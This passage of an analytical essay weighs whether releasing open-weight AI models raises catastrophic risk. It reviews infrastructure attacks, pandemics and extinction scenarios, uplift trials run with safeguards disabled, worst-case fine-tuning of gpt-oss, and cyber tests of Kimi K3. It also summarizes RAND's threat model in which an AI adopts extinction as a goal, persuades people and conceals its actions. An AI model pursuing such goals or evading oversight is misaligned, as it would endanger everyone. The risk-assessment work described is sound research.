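The Congo outbreak also slowed before any vaccine against the virus was available outside small safety trials. Reported deaths rose from just over 2,000 in mid-August to about 3,500 in mid-September, a doubling time of around 40 days. Confirmed cases stood at 7,200 on 13 September, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026). Comparing that with WHO's December figure gives a doubling time of about 100 days between the two dates. The slowdown is probably due to health workers'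 efforts to isolate patients and people's own caution. But WHO reports that teams follow up only 79 to 84 percent of patients' contacts, against a target of 95 percent, so some of the slowdown may reflect uncounted cases. Uganda did better against the same virus, detecting its outbreak within six days and confirming only 20 cases by 8 July, 15 of them imported.

A late defense is still worth having. Watson and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 vaccines, which reached the public eleven months after the virus's genome was published, prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year. *Optimizing infectious disease mitigation under dynamic conditions* (2025) models an epidemic in Germany that starts with about 8,000 infected people, and adds up the costs of the disease and of the measures against it. The total rises with each day the measures are delayed, but it always stays below the cost of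 an uncontrolled epidemic.

These are good reasons to doubt that an engineered disease would simply follow the first row of the growth table, but they are weaker for a disease much more contagious than COVID-19. If R is 10, people have to prevent 90 percent of infections until a vaccine arrives. A deadlier disease would frighten people into caution sooner, but it might also keep hospital, water plant and power station staff at home, which could cause the infrastructure failures described above. Much would depend on measures that work from the first day, such as masks, cleaner indoor air and early-warning networks.

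### What AI could speed up

AI can help most with analysis. It can predict the shapes of a virus's proteins, suggest which parts a vaccine should target and search existing drugs for ones that might work. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat cites VaxSeer, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology system for choosing flu vaccine strains, whose choices did better than WHO's in nine of ten past seasons. But Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days, and 332 days passed between the genome's publication and the first vaccination, so an AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have shortened the wait by less than 1 percent.

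Developers could gain more by using AI before an outbreak to prepare and test candidate vaccines for whole families of viruses, so that some of the laboratory work would already be finished when an outbreak began. Earlier detection would also help by leaving more time for every later step, and AI can search health records and news reports for unusual clusters of illness. But early warning is of limited use without a suitable test, which people lacked when they noticed suspicious cases in the Congo outbreak in March. Developers need patient samples to check that a new test works, and over 90 percent of those consulted in a 2025 assessment cited by the secretariat called access to samples a critical constraint.

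Trials are harder to speed up. Before authorizing a COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use, American regulators wanted half of the participants to have at least two months of follow-up after their last dose, and software can't shorten that wait. A trial also has to wait until enough participants have been exposed to the virus. The Congo trial recruits contacts of confirmed patients, so gaps in contact tracing can slow it down. Regulators can save time by accepting less evidence. They approve the yearly flu vaccine without a new large trial, for example, because it is a small change to a familiar product. Doing the same for a new kind of vaccine would be riskier.

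After that, the pace depends mostly on factories and deliveries. The Serum Institute of India took only 14 days to make enough active ingredient for the first trials of one Bundibugyo vaccine, partly because CEPI had already paid for the technology and worked with the company for years. Supplying billions of people needs far more capacity, along with cold storage, nurses and people willing to be vaccinated. Likewise, AI could help operators of a damaged grid plan a restart or decide where to send spare transformers, but a factory still has to build the missing ones and somebody has to move them to the site.

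## Degrees of irreversible harm, from infrastructure attacks to extinction

Most losses lie on a continuum of reversibility, although debates about open release often sort harms into reversible and irreversible. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) argues that this division breaks down because time runs only one way. Someone who plays tennis instead of working, for example, has lost that afternoon forever. The useful question is how much it would cost to restore the earlier situation. For rare attacks, it also matters how long recovery takes and whether society can still respond and learn in the meantime.

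| Level | Example | Lost for good | What people can rebuild | Ability to respond and learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short outage | Ukraine, 2015 and 2016 | Some equipment | Power, within hours | Intact |
| Costly damage | NotPetya, 2017 | Some data and about $10 billion | Computer systems, in days to months | Intact |
| Regional collapse | Puerto Rico, 2017 | Thousands of lives | The grid, in about 11 months | Weak locally, intact outside |
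| Pandemic that leaves a lasting disease | COVID-19 | Millions of lives | Economies, in a few years | Strained but intact |
| Collapse of civilization | No modern global case | Perhaps billions of lives, and much knowledge | Perhaps most things, over centuries | Mostly gone for generations |
| Extinction | None | Everyone, and all later generations | Nothing | Gone |

### Outages and wiped computers

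On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored it within about six hours. Repairs took longer, because the attackers had wiped computers and ruined devices that connected the control rooms to the substations. More than two months later, workers still had to operate some switches by hand. Another attack, on 17 December 2016, blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour.

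The 2016 attack could have been much worse. The security company Dragos concluded in 2019 that the attackers had also tried to disable devices that protect grid equipment, so that operators might damage it while restoring power. The attempt failed because the attackers made mistakes. If it had worked, parts of the city might have waited weeks or months for replacement equipment. Anyone compiling evidence on typical attacks from the length of outages would count this one as minor.

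NotPetya, the malware that crippled Maersk in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage worldwide, according to a White House estimate. The drug company Merck put its losses at about $870 million, and had to borrow doses of its HPV vaccine from a US government stockpile because it could not make enough. FedEx warned investors that its subsidiary TNT might never recover all its data. But the companies still had their staff, suppliers and customers, and they rebuilt nearly everything else.

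In 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over all three attacks. Supporters of the parity view can reasonably point out that a major power's hackers, attacking a country they wanted to harm, caused hours-long blackouts and a large repair bill. But the hackers may have held back, and the 2016 attack suggests they intended to do more damage than they did.

### Months without power

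No known cyberattack has shut down a whole region for months. The best modern evidence of what such a shutdown would do is Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017. It knocked out power across the island, and the last neighborhoods got it back about 11 months later. The government at first reported 64 deaths. Researchers at George Washington University later estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the end of February 2018. Harvard-led researchers surveyed households and estimated 4,645 for 2017 alone, with a range from 793 to 8,498. They attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care.

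The George Washington figure is about 0.09 percent of the island's population. The same death rate across the United States would mean about 300,000 deaths. But Puerto Rico received fuel, food and repair crews from a working mainland, and about 130,000 people left the island within a year. In a nationwide collapse, there would be no working mainland to send help or take people in. In 2008 William Graham, who chaired a congressional commission on attacks with electromagnetic pulses, told a hearing that without modern infrastructure the country could perhaps support 30 million people. That would mean some 270 million deaths, about a thousand times the number based on Puerto Rico's rate. Graham's estimate was a judgment about how many people a rural economy could support, and he had no model of how a real emergency would unfold, so the death toll could lie almost anywhere between 300,000 and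 270 million.

### A disease that stays

The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or about one person in 500. World output was back above its 2019 level by 2021. But the virus is still circulating and will probably keep killing people for the foreseeable future. People have eradicated only one human disease, smallpox, almost two centuries after the first vaccine.

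Some new diseases can be stopped, as health workers did with SARS in 2003 after about 8,000 cases. Others circulate for decades. In 1977, an influenza strain reappeared that was almost identical to one from the early 1950s, and many researchers suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. It circulated for 32 years, until the 2009 pandemic strain displaced it. That strain was fairly mild, but it suggests that a single human mistake can probably cause a disease to circulate for a generation.

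A society can still learn from harm at this level. COVID-19 left people with partial immunity and scientists with new vaccine technology. To that extent, the argument that people should watch for harm and then repair it holds up, though millions of people died in the process.

### Collapse and recovery

Researchers disagree about where global catastrophe begins. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports one definition that sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, and another that sets it at the deaths of 10 percent of the world's population. COVID-19 meets the lower threshold, but its death toll is about one-fiftieth of the higher one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also uses roughly 10 percent, and calls a disaster "catastrophic" only if humanity eventually recovers. RAND (2024), an American research institute, assessed six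 global threats for the US government and concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade.

Estimates of the damage at this level vary widely even when the cause is well understood. One group of climate modelers calculated that the famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. Another group predicted much less soot in the upper atmosphere, and so a milder outcome. A severe enough pandemic could also stop essential services, and ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that losing power and food supplies would quickly make cities uninhabitable.

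Whether survivors could rebuild depends partly on how many there are. If a population grows at a rate of g a year, the time it needs to return to its old size is:

years = ln(population before ÷ survivors) ÷ ln(1 + g)

The table starts from 8 billion people. A growth rate of 1 percent is close to today's, and 0.1 percent is a little faster than the average over the 1,700 years before industrialization.

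| Share killed | Survivors | Years to recover at 1% | Years to recover at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 5.3 billion | 41 | 406 |
| 90% | 800 million | 231 | 2,300 |
| 99% | 80 million | 463 | 4,600 |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | 926 | 9,200 |

Europe lost about a third of its people to the Black Death and took roughly 150 to 200 years to recover, but its towns, churches and universities survived throughout. The Americas fared worse. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90 percent of the indigenous population. Descendants of the survivors still live there, but the Aztec and Inca states never returned, partly because the colonists conquered them while they were weak.

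Grey and Segerie, citing a 2020 analysis by Luisa Rodriguez, consider a collapse without any recovery possible but extremely improbable. Survivors would have books, tools and scrap metal that earlier societies lacked. But people have already dug up the most accessible coal and ore, and a weakened society would be less able to withstand the next disaster. No worldwide industrial civilization has ever collapsed, so there is no real case to test either view against.

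### Extinction

In 2025 RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove this. They asked only whether an AI system could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

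The team expected some people to survive even if an AI system launched all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The explosions would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. Ordinary global warming also seemed insufficient to cause extinction, because people could move toward the poles. But secret mass production of far more potent greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

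The pandemic case was the hardest to judge. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team judged that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone infected. But an attacker would also have to reach isolated communities, which would cut themselves off. The researchers could not determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk, according to quotations in The Sociable.

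Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system would need to do four things to wipe out humanity: adopt extinction as an objective, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help and conceal its actions, and keep operating after society had collapsed. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* answers that an AI system that had already taken control would be in no hurry, and could use some people to kill others. This is a serious objection to relying on isolated survivors to prevent extinction, but it assumes a takeover. People who misused an open-weight model to start a pandemic would normally have no way to hunt down the survivors, though some might wish to. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, wanted to kill everyone except its own few thousand members.

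The published probabilities differ greatly. The philosopher Toby Ord gave several in *The Precipice* (2020), and ÓhÉigeartaigh collects these and others. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of the public in the United States and China and cites a recent survey of 80 specialists.

| Who estimated | What | Probability |
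|---|---|---|
| Researchers using the survival record of the human genus | Extinction from natural causes | Below 1 in 870,000 a year |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 over a century |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from any cause | 1 in 6 over a century |
| Specialists surveyed in 2008 | Extinction before 2100 | 19% |
| 80 specialists, recent survey | Extinction this century | 6% (median) |
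| American public | Extinction this century | 5% (median) |
| Chinese public | Extinction this century | 15% (median) |

Over a century, the limit for natural causes is about 1 in 8,700, so Ord's figure for engineered pandemics alone is almost 300 times higher. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who specialize in these risks, called extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely but did not rule it out. The philosopher David Thorstad has criticized Ord's pandemic figure as too high, and Ord himself offers it only as the right order of magnitude.

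Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In one survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the share who gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad ranged from 38 to 51 percent across wordings. All of these numbers are of little use in a decision about a particular model.

### Is the last one percent different?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. With today's population, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second would kill 80 million more. But the 80 million survivors of the first war could rebuild, and their descendants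 might live for a very long time. Parfit (2017) still held that the absence of future people would probably be very much worse, given what they might achieve in the next million or billion years.

Bostrom conservatively estimates that humanity's future could contain 10^16 lives, over a million times the number of people alive now. If each of those lives counts as much as a living person's, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than the certain death of everyone alive today.

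Bostrom calls a risk existential if it could end intelligent life from Earth prematurely, or could permanently ruin most of the good future that such life might otherwise have. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions include a collapse of civilization without recovery and a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, prefers to define existential catastrophe by expected value, meaning the value people could reasonably expect the future to hold after the event. If the definition depended on how much future value people actually lose, nobody living through a collapse could be sure that it qualified, because a recovery might begin centuries later. Among these levels of harm, only extinction is certain to be permanent.

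Some philosophers reject Parfit's ranking because they think an outcome is bad only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills 8 billion people, and the loss of later generations adds little or nothing. Each death is as irreversible in a pandemic that kills 1 percent of people as in one that kills everyone, and the recovery of the species makes no difference to those who die or to parents who lose a child. Others argue that talk of extinction distracts from disasters already under way, or that governments could use the threat of extinction to justify authoritarian measures.

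In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of Parfit's question to the public, with 80 percent dead instead of 99. Participants compared the difference between no catastrophe and 80 percent dead with the difference between 80 percent dead and extinction. Among British participants who ranked the three outcomes as expected, only 23 percent thought the second difference was greater. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers reminded people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they described a wonderful future for the survivors. Americans showed the same pattern at somewhat lower levels. Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the victims and overlook the future. Their results fit that explanation, but the prompts also pointed participants toward one answer, so the survey cannot show which judgment is better.

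### Which permanent losses deserve special caution

Irreversibility justifies caution only when the change is also large and for the worse. Sunstein notes, for example, that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but needs no special policy. On this view, irreversibility amplifies harm. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) therefore sets out a separate principle for catastrophes, under which regulators should guard against the worst cases partly because people fail to appreciate the expected value of enormous losses.

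Sunstein finds two further ideas in the word "irreversible". The first, from economics, is that keeping options open has value while information is missing, so it can be worth paying to delay a final choice. The second, from ethics, is that some things, such as a species of elephant, are unique, and money cannot replace them as it can replace a car. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that a loss can be irreparable even when a remedy exists, if the remedy is not enough.

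These ideas apply to different levels of the scale. Most of NotPetya's damage was permanent only in that the money was spent. Each death in Puerto Rico was a unique loss, but so is each death on the roads, and societies accept some road deaths for the sake of travel. A new disease that stays is closest to what environmentalists usually fear, a lasting, large-scale worsening of the conditions everyone lives under. Extinction is the extreme case of a unique loss.

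Sunstein also warns that there can be irreversible losses on every side of a decision. Cutting fossil fuels may mean more nuclear power, which has its own permanent dangers. Likewise, if restricting an AI model delayed a medicine by a year, the deaths of patients who went without it would be as irreversible as deaths from an attack, so a fair comparison has to count both.

### What the argument against parity needs

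Much of the case against judging open release by average parity survives if extinction is impossible.

| Claim | Harm it requires |
|---|---|
| A quiet record is weak evidence about the largest losses | Any heavy-tailed loss, even of money |
| One success can outweigh many blocked attacks | Mass death or a regional collapse |
| Defense that starts after the attack comes too late for many people | Mass death |
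| Nobody gets a chance to learn from the failure | Extinction, or a collapse without recovery |
| Survivors' records understate the danger | Extinction, or a collapse that leaves no records |
| Even a tiny risk outweighs every benefit of release | Extinction, and great weight on future lives |

Grey and Segerie write that learning from an existential catastrophe is impossible by definition. This is true, but it does not apply to a pandemic that kills 80 million people. Survivors would learn a great deal, though they could apply those lessons only to later releases.

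In the reply to Tabarrok, O'Keefe argues that the rising peaks in war deaths matter more than the flat trend. This argument relies on Parfit's view that killing everyone is many times worse than killing half of humanity. A reader who rejects that view can still worry about the peaks, because a war that killed half of humanity would be terrible, but has less reason to let them override everything else.

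An invented example shows how much depends on the premise. Suppose that releasing a model adds a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 80 million people, which is 800 expected deaths a year. If the model also saves 1,000 lives a year through better medicine, the expected benefit is slightly larger than the expected harm, and an opponent of release has to dispute the numbers or give a reason to weigh one huge loss more heavily than many small ones. If the same 1 in 100,000 chance is of extinction, the expected loss is 80,000 lives a year among people now alive, and 100 billion if Bostrom's future generations are counted. No plausible medical benefit could match that second figure. The RAND team's doubts about isolated survivors therefore mostly weaken arguments that depend on future generations, and hardly affect the case built on 80 million deaths.

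## Whether open models make catastrophic attacks more likely

The yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 in the last example is an invented number. Nobody can observe the real one, so researchers split the risk into parts and estimate each part separately. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use three parts for terrorism:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

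They judge that AI help with planning will probably raise both the attempt rate and the success rate. They are less sure about severity, because somebody still has to physically carry out the attack. They estimate the direction of each change but not its size. They also assume that violent groups get hold of capable models, and open release is one way that could happen.

### The factors a model could change

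*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models in more detail a scenario in which a lone person or very small group makes a virus and starts an epidemic. The model has six factors: how many people have a given level of training, what share of them could make such a virus, how many of them the police or other safeguards would stop, what share would try in a given year, how often a release would grow into an epidemic, and how many people it would kill. The table compares a baseline with a future in which AI coaches people through the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody adds new safeguards.

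| Factor | Baseline | With AI coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Able to make the virus: 150,000 laboratory biologists with doctorates | 20% | 40% |
| Able to make the virus: 20 million science graduates | 1% | 11% |
| Able to make the virus: 200 million others | 0.1% | 1% |
| People able to do it, after allowing for those whom safeguards stop | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Would try in a given year: biologists with doctorates | 0.3 per million | 0.3 per million |
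| Would try in a given year: science graduates | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Would try in a given year: others | 0.01 per million | 0.02 per million |
| Release grows into an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Chance of such an epidemic per year | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The totals come from simulations over a range of values for each factor, so they differ somewhat from the product of the central figures. The number of capable people grows elevenfold, but the yearly chance grows only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups in which a smaller share want to try. If AI also helped people discover new dangerous viruses, Righetti's estimate would rise to 50,000 expected deaths a year.

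These figures rest heavily on judgment, since no such attack has ever happened. Righetti's 90 percent range for the yearly chance with AI coaching runs from 0.15 percent, which is the central estimate without AI, to about 13 percent. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower figures, estimating that AI coaching raises the yearly chance from 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

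Righetti's factors apply to both open and closed models, but publishing the weights would change several of them further because no provider could refuse requests or report suspicious users.

| Factor | What any capable model could change | What open weights add |
|---|---|---|
| People willing to attack | Little, though some may try because success looks likelier | Little |
| Attempts | More people have enough skill to start | No refusals, and no account for a provider to close |
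| Success at each step | Advice, and help when something goes wrong | Freedom to retrain the model for the task |
| Getting caught | Advice on avoiding attention | No provider who can see the conversation |
| Harm if the attack works | Possibly more dangerous designs | Help that nobody can withdraw during the emergency |

The safeguards on closed models also sometimes fail, which reduces the added risk from open ones. According to *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), the US Government Accountability Office reported on 18 November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them, including bombings and attacks on the electricity grid. To that extent, plotters can get help with planning whether or not anyone publishes weights.

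### Studies of biological uplift

To estimate the success rate, researchers measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to a person's existing ability to do something harmful. The earliest studies are out of date because they tested models far weaker than today's. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had students without scientific training question chatbots for an hour about how someone might cause a pandemic. The answers were worrying, but there was no comparison group using only a search engine, so the researchers could not tell what the chatbots had added. Later that year, Gopal and colleagues gave participants two versions of the open-weight model Llama 2. The original usually refused malicious requests, but a copy without the refusal training gave some participants nearly all the key information they were looking for.

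In a 2024 RAND study, twelve teams of three people planned a biological attack over seven weeks, some with a chatbot and the internet and some with the internet alone. Experts who scored the plans found no statistically significant difference between the two sets. The same year, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group its GPT-4 model. Those with GPT-4 gave more accurate answers, by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

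Models then improved quickly on written tests. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices solved about 5 percent of computer-based biology problems with the internet alone and over 17 percent with AI. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and their accuracy was about 3.5 times as high. AI made no clear difference on one of the tests, which asked for long answers about virology.

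Anthropic has run trials with people who have doctorates in biology. In 2025, those who used its Claude Opus 4.5 scored about twice as high on a written virology task as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial with 33 participants, those who used Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though the judges considered none of the plans fully viable. These gains are substantial, but the trials tested only written work.

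### Novices in a real laboratory

Before 2026, the few public studies of hands-on laboratory work were short or had at most ten participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial that the research organization Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants worked alone and without instruction on five tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

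Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, which 69 percent of the AI group managed and 55 percent of the others. The AI group also got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a quarter less likely) to 2.62.

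This trial is the best public evidence that AI gave novices little practical help in mid-2025, but so few people finished that a large effect could have gone unnoticed. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the upper end, about 17 percent of the AI group would finish, over ten percentage points more than the group without AI. Righetti's AI-coaching scenario assumes roughly a ten-point gain among science graduates, though for a harder virus and with help in planning as well.

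Participants in the trial did not face some of the difficulties an attacker would. They had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain their own materials, and did the steps separately without having to join them into one project. But the trial may also have understated how much AI can help. Many participants used the models poorly, two in five of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to look at, and the models are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

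Specialists and superforecasters surveyed before the results came out predicted completion rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it, far more uplift than the trial found. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters in the same survey project thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. They expected total risk to grow much less than laboratory skill because skill is only one of several factors in that risk.

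### Practical skill that is hard to write down

The trial bears on an older argument against fears of bioterrorism. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and by watching others, and find hard to put into words. On this view, a chatbot can provide instructions but not the skill to follow them. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) listed the idea that amateur biology would equip bioterrorists as one of the field's "myths". In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that even state programs struggled because such skills do not transfer easily between places.

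Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of how hard biological attacks are. The cult had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and worked on biological weapons for several years in the early 1990s. It released them in the Tokyo area, but investigators found no resulting deaths, and it used a chemical weapon in its 1995 subway attack. Since the cult failed with these resources, a lone beginner with a chatbot seems unlikely to succeed.

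*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) draws the opposite lesson from Aum and argues that similar groups could do far more damage with AI guidance. Nobody can rerun the case to test this. The claim is plausible up to a point, because Aum made basic mistakes that a knowledgeable adviser might have caught, but no adviser could have made its staff patient or careful.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety tests give false reassurance when they count on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out difficult chemistry to build a bomb, and argue that people can put the elements of success in such projects into words. They also questioned three models from 2024 about producing a live virus and judged the guidance accurate. One was Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone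 can download. The paper shows that the information was available from an open model. But because Brent and McKelvey did the questioning themselves and could recognize a good answer, it doesn't show whether a beginner could have used that information.

The Active Site trial provides some evidence for each side. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, presumably because video shows physical technique. Yet more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, a task that specialists had expected to be hard without a teacher. A design task proved harder than expected, and the models often gave wrong answers on it. Hong and colleagues note that newer models specialized in biology make considerably fewer such errors. So part of what stopped the novices was bad advice, which is easier to fix than a lack of manual skill.

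Laboratory automation could eventually weaken the objection by reducing how much skilled handwork a project needs. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes early projects in which AI plans the experiments and people carry them out, and a possible later stage in which machines do some of the physical work. For now, practical skill still spreads mostly through people. Kempkey and colleagues think that attackers learn things in war zones that they can't learn from openly available AI, such as how to make a weapon work under real conditions.

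### A deliberate attempt to find the worst case

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, in August 2025, its researchers tested how much harm a capable attacker could do with it. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how they retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of risk in both fields. In biology, it may have been slightly more capable than the other open-weight models of the time. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish the models.

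This is close to the assessment that Tse and colleagues propose for open models, and it is more useful than a trial with the unmodified model. But OpenAI tested the model on benchmarks, with no people in a laboratory, so the result depends on how well the benchmarks track real danger. The comparison with o3 is also less reassuring than it sounds, since o3 had already outscored most virologists on questions about their own work. Finally, the test covered only what OpenAI's staff could achieve in 2025, and anyone who still has the weights can apply better methods later.

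### Kimi K3 and simulated hacking

Computer attacks are easier to test, because a model can carry out the whole attack itself. In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, days before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test of how far each model could get in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, and a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

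| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on the exploit test | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 for the two best |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exploit scores. People who favor open release can take some comfort from Kimi K3's lag. The models best at hacking were still closed, so their providers could restrict that ability, and their customers, including defenders, had it first.

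However, the gap is smaller in practical use than in these measurements, because the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to test what the models could do, and the public versions keep the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Open models also keep catching up, since The Decoder reports that the British institute had put them four to seven months behind closed ones. If that holds, an open-weight model will match July's best by about February 2027.

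Kimi K3's average of 17 steps shows its typical performance, but its one complete run in ten matters more for an attack that needs to work only once. By the repeated-attempts formula, someone who ran the model 22 times under the same conditions would have about a 90 percent chance of at least one full success. But the simulated network had no defenders or security software, and the model lost nothing by setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network, and the network's designers had built in a route to the end. In a defended network, the first few failures might alert staff, who would close the route before the twenty-second attempt.

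The institutes therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself. That is serious for the many organizations that install updates late, but causing a long infrastructure collapse is much harder. An attacker would need to get from office computers into the equipment that controls a power grid, understand that particular grid, defeat its protective devices, and do this at several sites at nearly the same time. The network test covered none of these steps. The Russian hackers who blacked out part of Kyiv in 2016 had state backing and still failed to disable the protective devices. The assessment is good evidence that open models make ordinary break-ins easier, but much weaker evidence about months-long blackouts.

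### What an average can hide

The most informative trials measure the average gain of novices, but the chance of a catastrophe may depend on a few people with unusual skill, patience or resources. Suppose 1,000 people try a difficult task, with and without a model. Most are novices, whom the model sometimes misleads, but twenty have enough training to tell its good advice from its bad. The average result can hide the model's effect on those twenty.

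| Group | People | Success without the model | Success with the model | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 980 | 5% | 4.5% | 49 → 44 |
| Trained users | 20 | 20% | 45% | 4 → 9 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 53 → 53 |

The model's average uplift is practically zero, but it makes a trained user 2.25 times as likely to succeed. It would add practically no risk if attackers were a random sample of the 1,000, but would more than double the danger of each attempt if only trained people attacked. A trial could easily miss the effect on trained users, because a random group of 77 people from this population would include one or two of them on average, and none about a fifth of the time.

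The Active Site trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Hong and colleagues looked for a group of participants who had benefited unusually much and found none. Neither prior experience with biology nor heavy use of the models made a clear difference, though they could check this only for the task of growing cells. These results are evidence against a hidden group of beginners who benefit greatly.

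Other results suggest that people with more knowledge benefit more from a model. In OpenAI's study, biologists gained more from GPT-4 than students did, and Anthropic's trials found large gains among people with doctorates. GovAI argues that AI agents, which can run software and work through long tasks on their own, increase what experts can achieve by letting them try many more designs. Nobody appears to have published a trial of AI with experienced biologists in a physical laboratory, so it is unclear whether their gains on paper would carry over to laboratory work.

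A sceptic can reply that the best-placed people were already dangerous and are very few. In Righetti's model, AI coaching doubles the share of biologists with doctorates who could make a virus, but there are only 150,000 of them. Most of the added risk comes from the 20 million science graduates, for whom the share rises elevenfold. If that is right, a trial with undergraduates comes close to measuring the number that matters most, and the small effect it found is more reassuring than the table above would suggest. The answer depends on who would attack. A model that helps only a few hundred experts adds little risk unless one of them wants to kill people, in which case it adds a great deal.

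### The users so far

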